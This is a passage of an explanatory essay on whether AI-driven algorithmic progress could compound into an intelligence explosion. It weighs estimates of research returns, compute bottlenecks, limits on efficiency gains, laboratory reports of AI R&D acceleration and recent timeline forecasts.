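Researchers can estimate the ratio without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort also grows steadily, the extra effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty. In the model, this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

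λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and the growth of research effort at 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, or factors of about 2.5 and 2.4 a year. The ratio of the two logarithmic rates is 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates. The one the paper describes as closest to the right quantity uses the prices of open-weight models to infer how fast the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. That estimate alone is 1.17, which would raise the ratio to 1.36, but it relies on a few models over a short period.

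The efficiency measure matters because the loop depends on how efficiently a laboratory can run AI researchers, not how efficiently it can train them. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, used training efficiency in their estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the growth of laboratory staff at two- to threefold a year. If training efficiency triples each year, the ratio lies between 1.0 and 1.6.

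*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed on this question. *GATE* summarizes the study's result as a ratio of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that the returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence is "not conclusive". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces the research for a wider audience.

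These central estimates are all at or above 1, which favours compounding, but their uncertainty is much larger than their distance from 1. *GATE* allows for roughly a factor of ten in β. If that range is centred on 0.32, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and calls the available measures of research effort and results very imperfect. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

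The ratio is much lower for technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, based on data from 1930 to 2015. At the resulting ratio of 0.31, growth would slow sharply even if machines did all the research. Software may really be different, or it may be at an early stage when improvements are still easy to find.

### Researchers without computers

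Most of the ratios above count only staff as research effort, but AI research also needs computing for experiments. Suppose staff and computing are equally important, so that effort is the square root of their product. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and experimental computing fourfold, effort grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A threefold gain in efficiency then implies a ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.2 when only staff is counted.

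Holding computing fixed also changes the threshold for accelerating growth. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41%, so λ/β would have to exceed 2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a more general formula in which labour may be a good or a poor substitute for computing. If labour is a good substitute, a laboratory can use more of it to make up for scarce chips, for example by planning experiments better. If labour is a poor substitute, effort approaches a ceiling set by the chips, no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory adds. Growth could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one easier to find (a negative β).

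Discovered optimizations partly escape this limit because they lower the cost of experiments as well as the cost of researchers. A kernel that halves the computing time of a training run lets a laboratory do twice as many runs on the same chips. If efficiency gains applied to all experimental computing in this way, effort would again rise in proportion to A, and the threshold would return to 1.

But saved compute lets researchers run more experiments only if the experiments can stay the same size. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithms suited to GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4. If researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models, the saved compute goes into bigger experiments rather than more of them.

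### Ceilings, and gains that come from scale

Better kernels can't make a program run faster than the chip's maximum speed. If a training program uses 40% of that speed, perfect kernels could make it at most 2.5 times as fast, a limit that about 92 successive gains of 1% would reach. A new chip has a higher maximum speed but often needs new kernels, so part of the search effort goes into recovering lost efficiency. Some searches can't produce any further gains. For example, there is no shorter program than the best known one for sorting four elements with AlphaDev's instructions.

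Algorithms that let a model learn more from the same number of operations have no such obvious limit. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of past progress came from a few changes whose benefit depends on scale.

Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one in small training runs, but saves a further factor of 1.5 each time the computing grows tenfold. If the largest runs grow a millionfold over some years, the saving reaches 1.5⁶, or about 11-fold. Measured efficiency would improve year after year because the runs were getting larger, even though researchers had made only one discovery.

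If much of the measured progress is like this, the ratios above are too high for a loop with fixed computing power, because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger runs. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted curves to data on past models and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed almost nothing compared with improvements that help equally at every size. The disagreement matters because that study is also the source of the estimate that efficiency triples each year.

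Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most valuable algorithmic changes may look modest in small experiments, so they are hard to identify without a lot of computing. Automated searches that score candidates on small models would therefore tend to discard such changes and keep ones whose advantage shrinks as models grow, as Muon's did in published tests.

### What the laboratories report

If discovered improvements were already compounding strongly, the laboratories that use them most should be speeding up. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing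 and organizational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that this includes designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and finding bugs. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

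The two statements can both be true. If automated search makes a tenth of the research work ten times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1. Researchers doing that tenth would notice a large change even if the laboratory's overall progress looked ordinary. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of acceleration, because they may be different sizes of the same model family. Kavukcuoglu's claim would be easier to judge if it included a number.

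The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on models, computing and staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

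Their estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other laboratories. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own account is similar but more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly put its speed-up below a factor of 2 in August, but in the private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

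The published summaries give no separate figure for discovered kernels, optimizers or architectures. AI also helps researchers write code, run experiments and analyse results, and any of these could account for most of the speed-up. A twofold speed-up would therefore be good evidence that AI is accelerating AI research but much weaker evidence that discovered optimizations are compounding.

### Two forecasts

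The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 2^0.8, the result of attributing 80% of the doubling to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

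Lifland and colleagues now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will probably reach the point in 2027 where it would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A more detailed model with feedback from automation gives a median of February 2027, but the date is later if they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May.

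METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the new forecast, so the forecast is not independent support for the assessment. Applying the same 80% share to METR's full range gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.1 and 2.3. At the low end, there would be little acceleration to extrapolate.

Gundlach and colleagues are more sceptical. If most efficiency gains depend on scale, they argue, shortages of energy or chips, or legal limits on computing, could also substantially slow algorithmic progress. Automated search would remove that constraint only if it found improvements that work without ever larger training runs.
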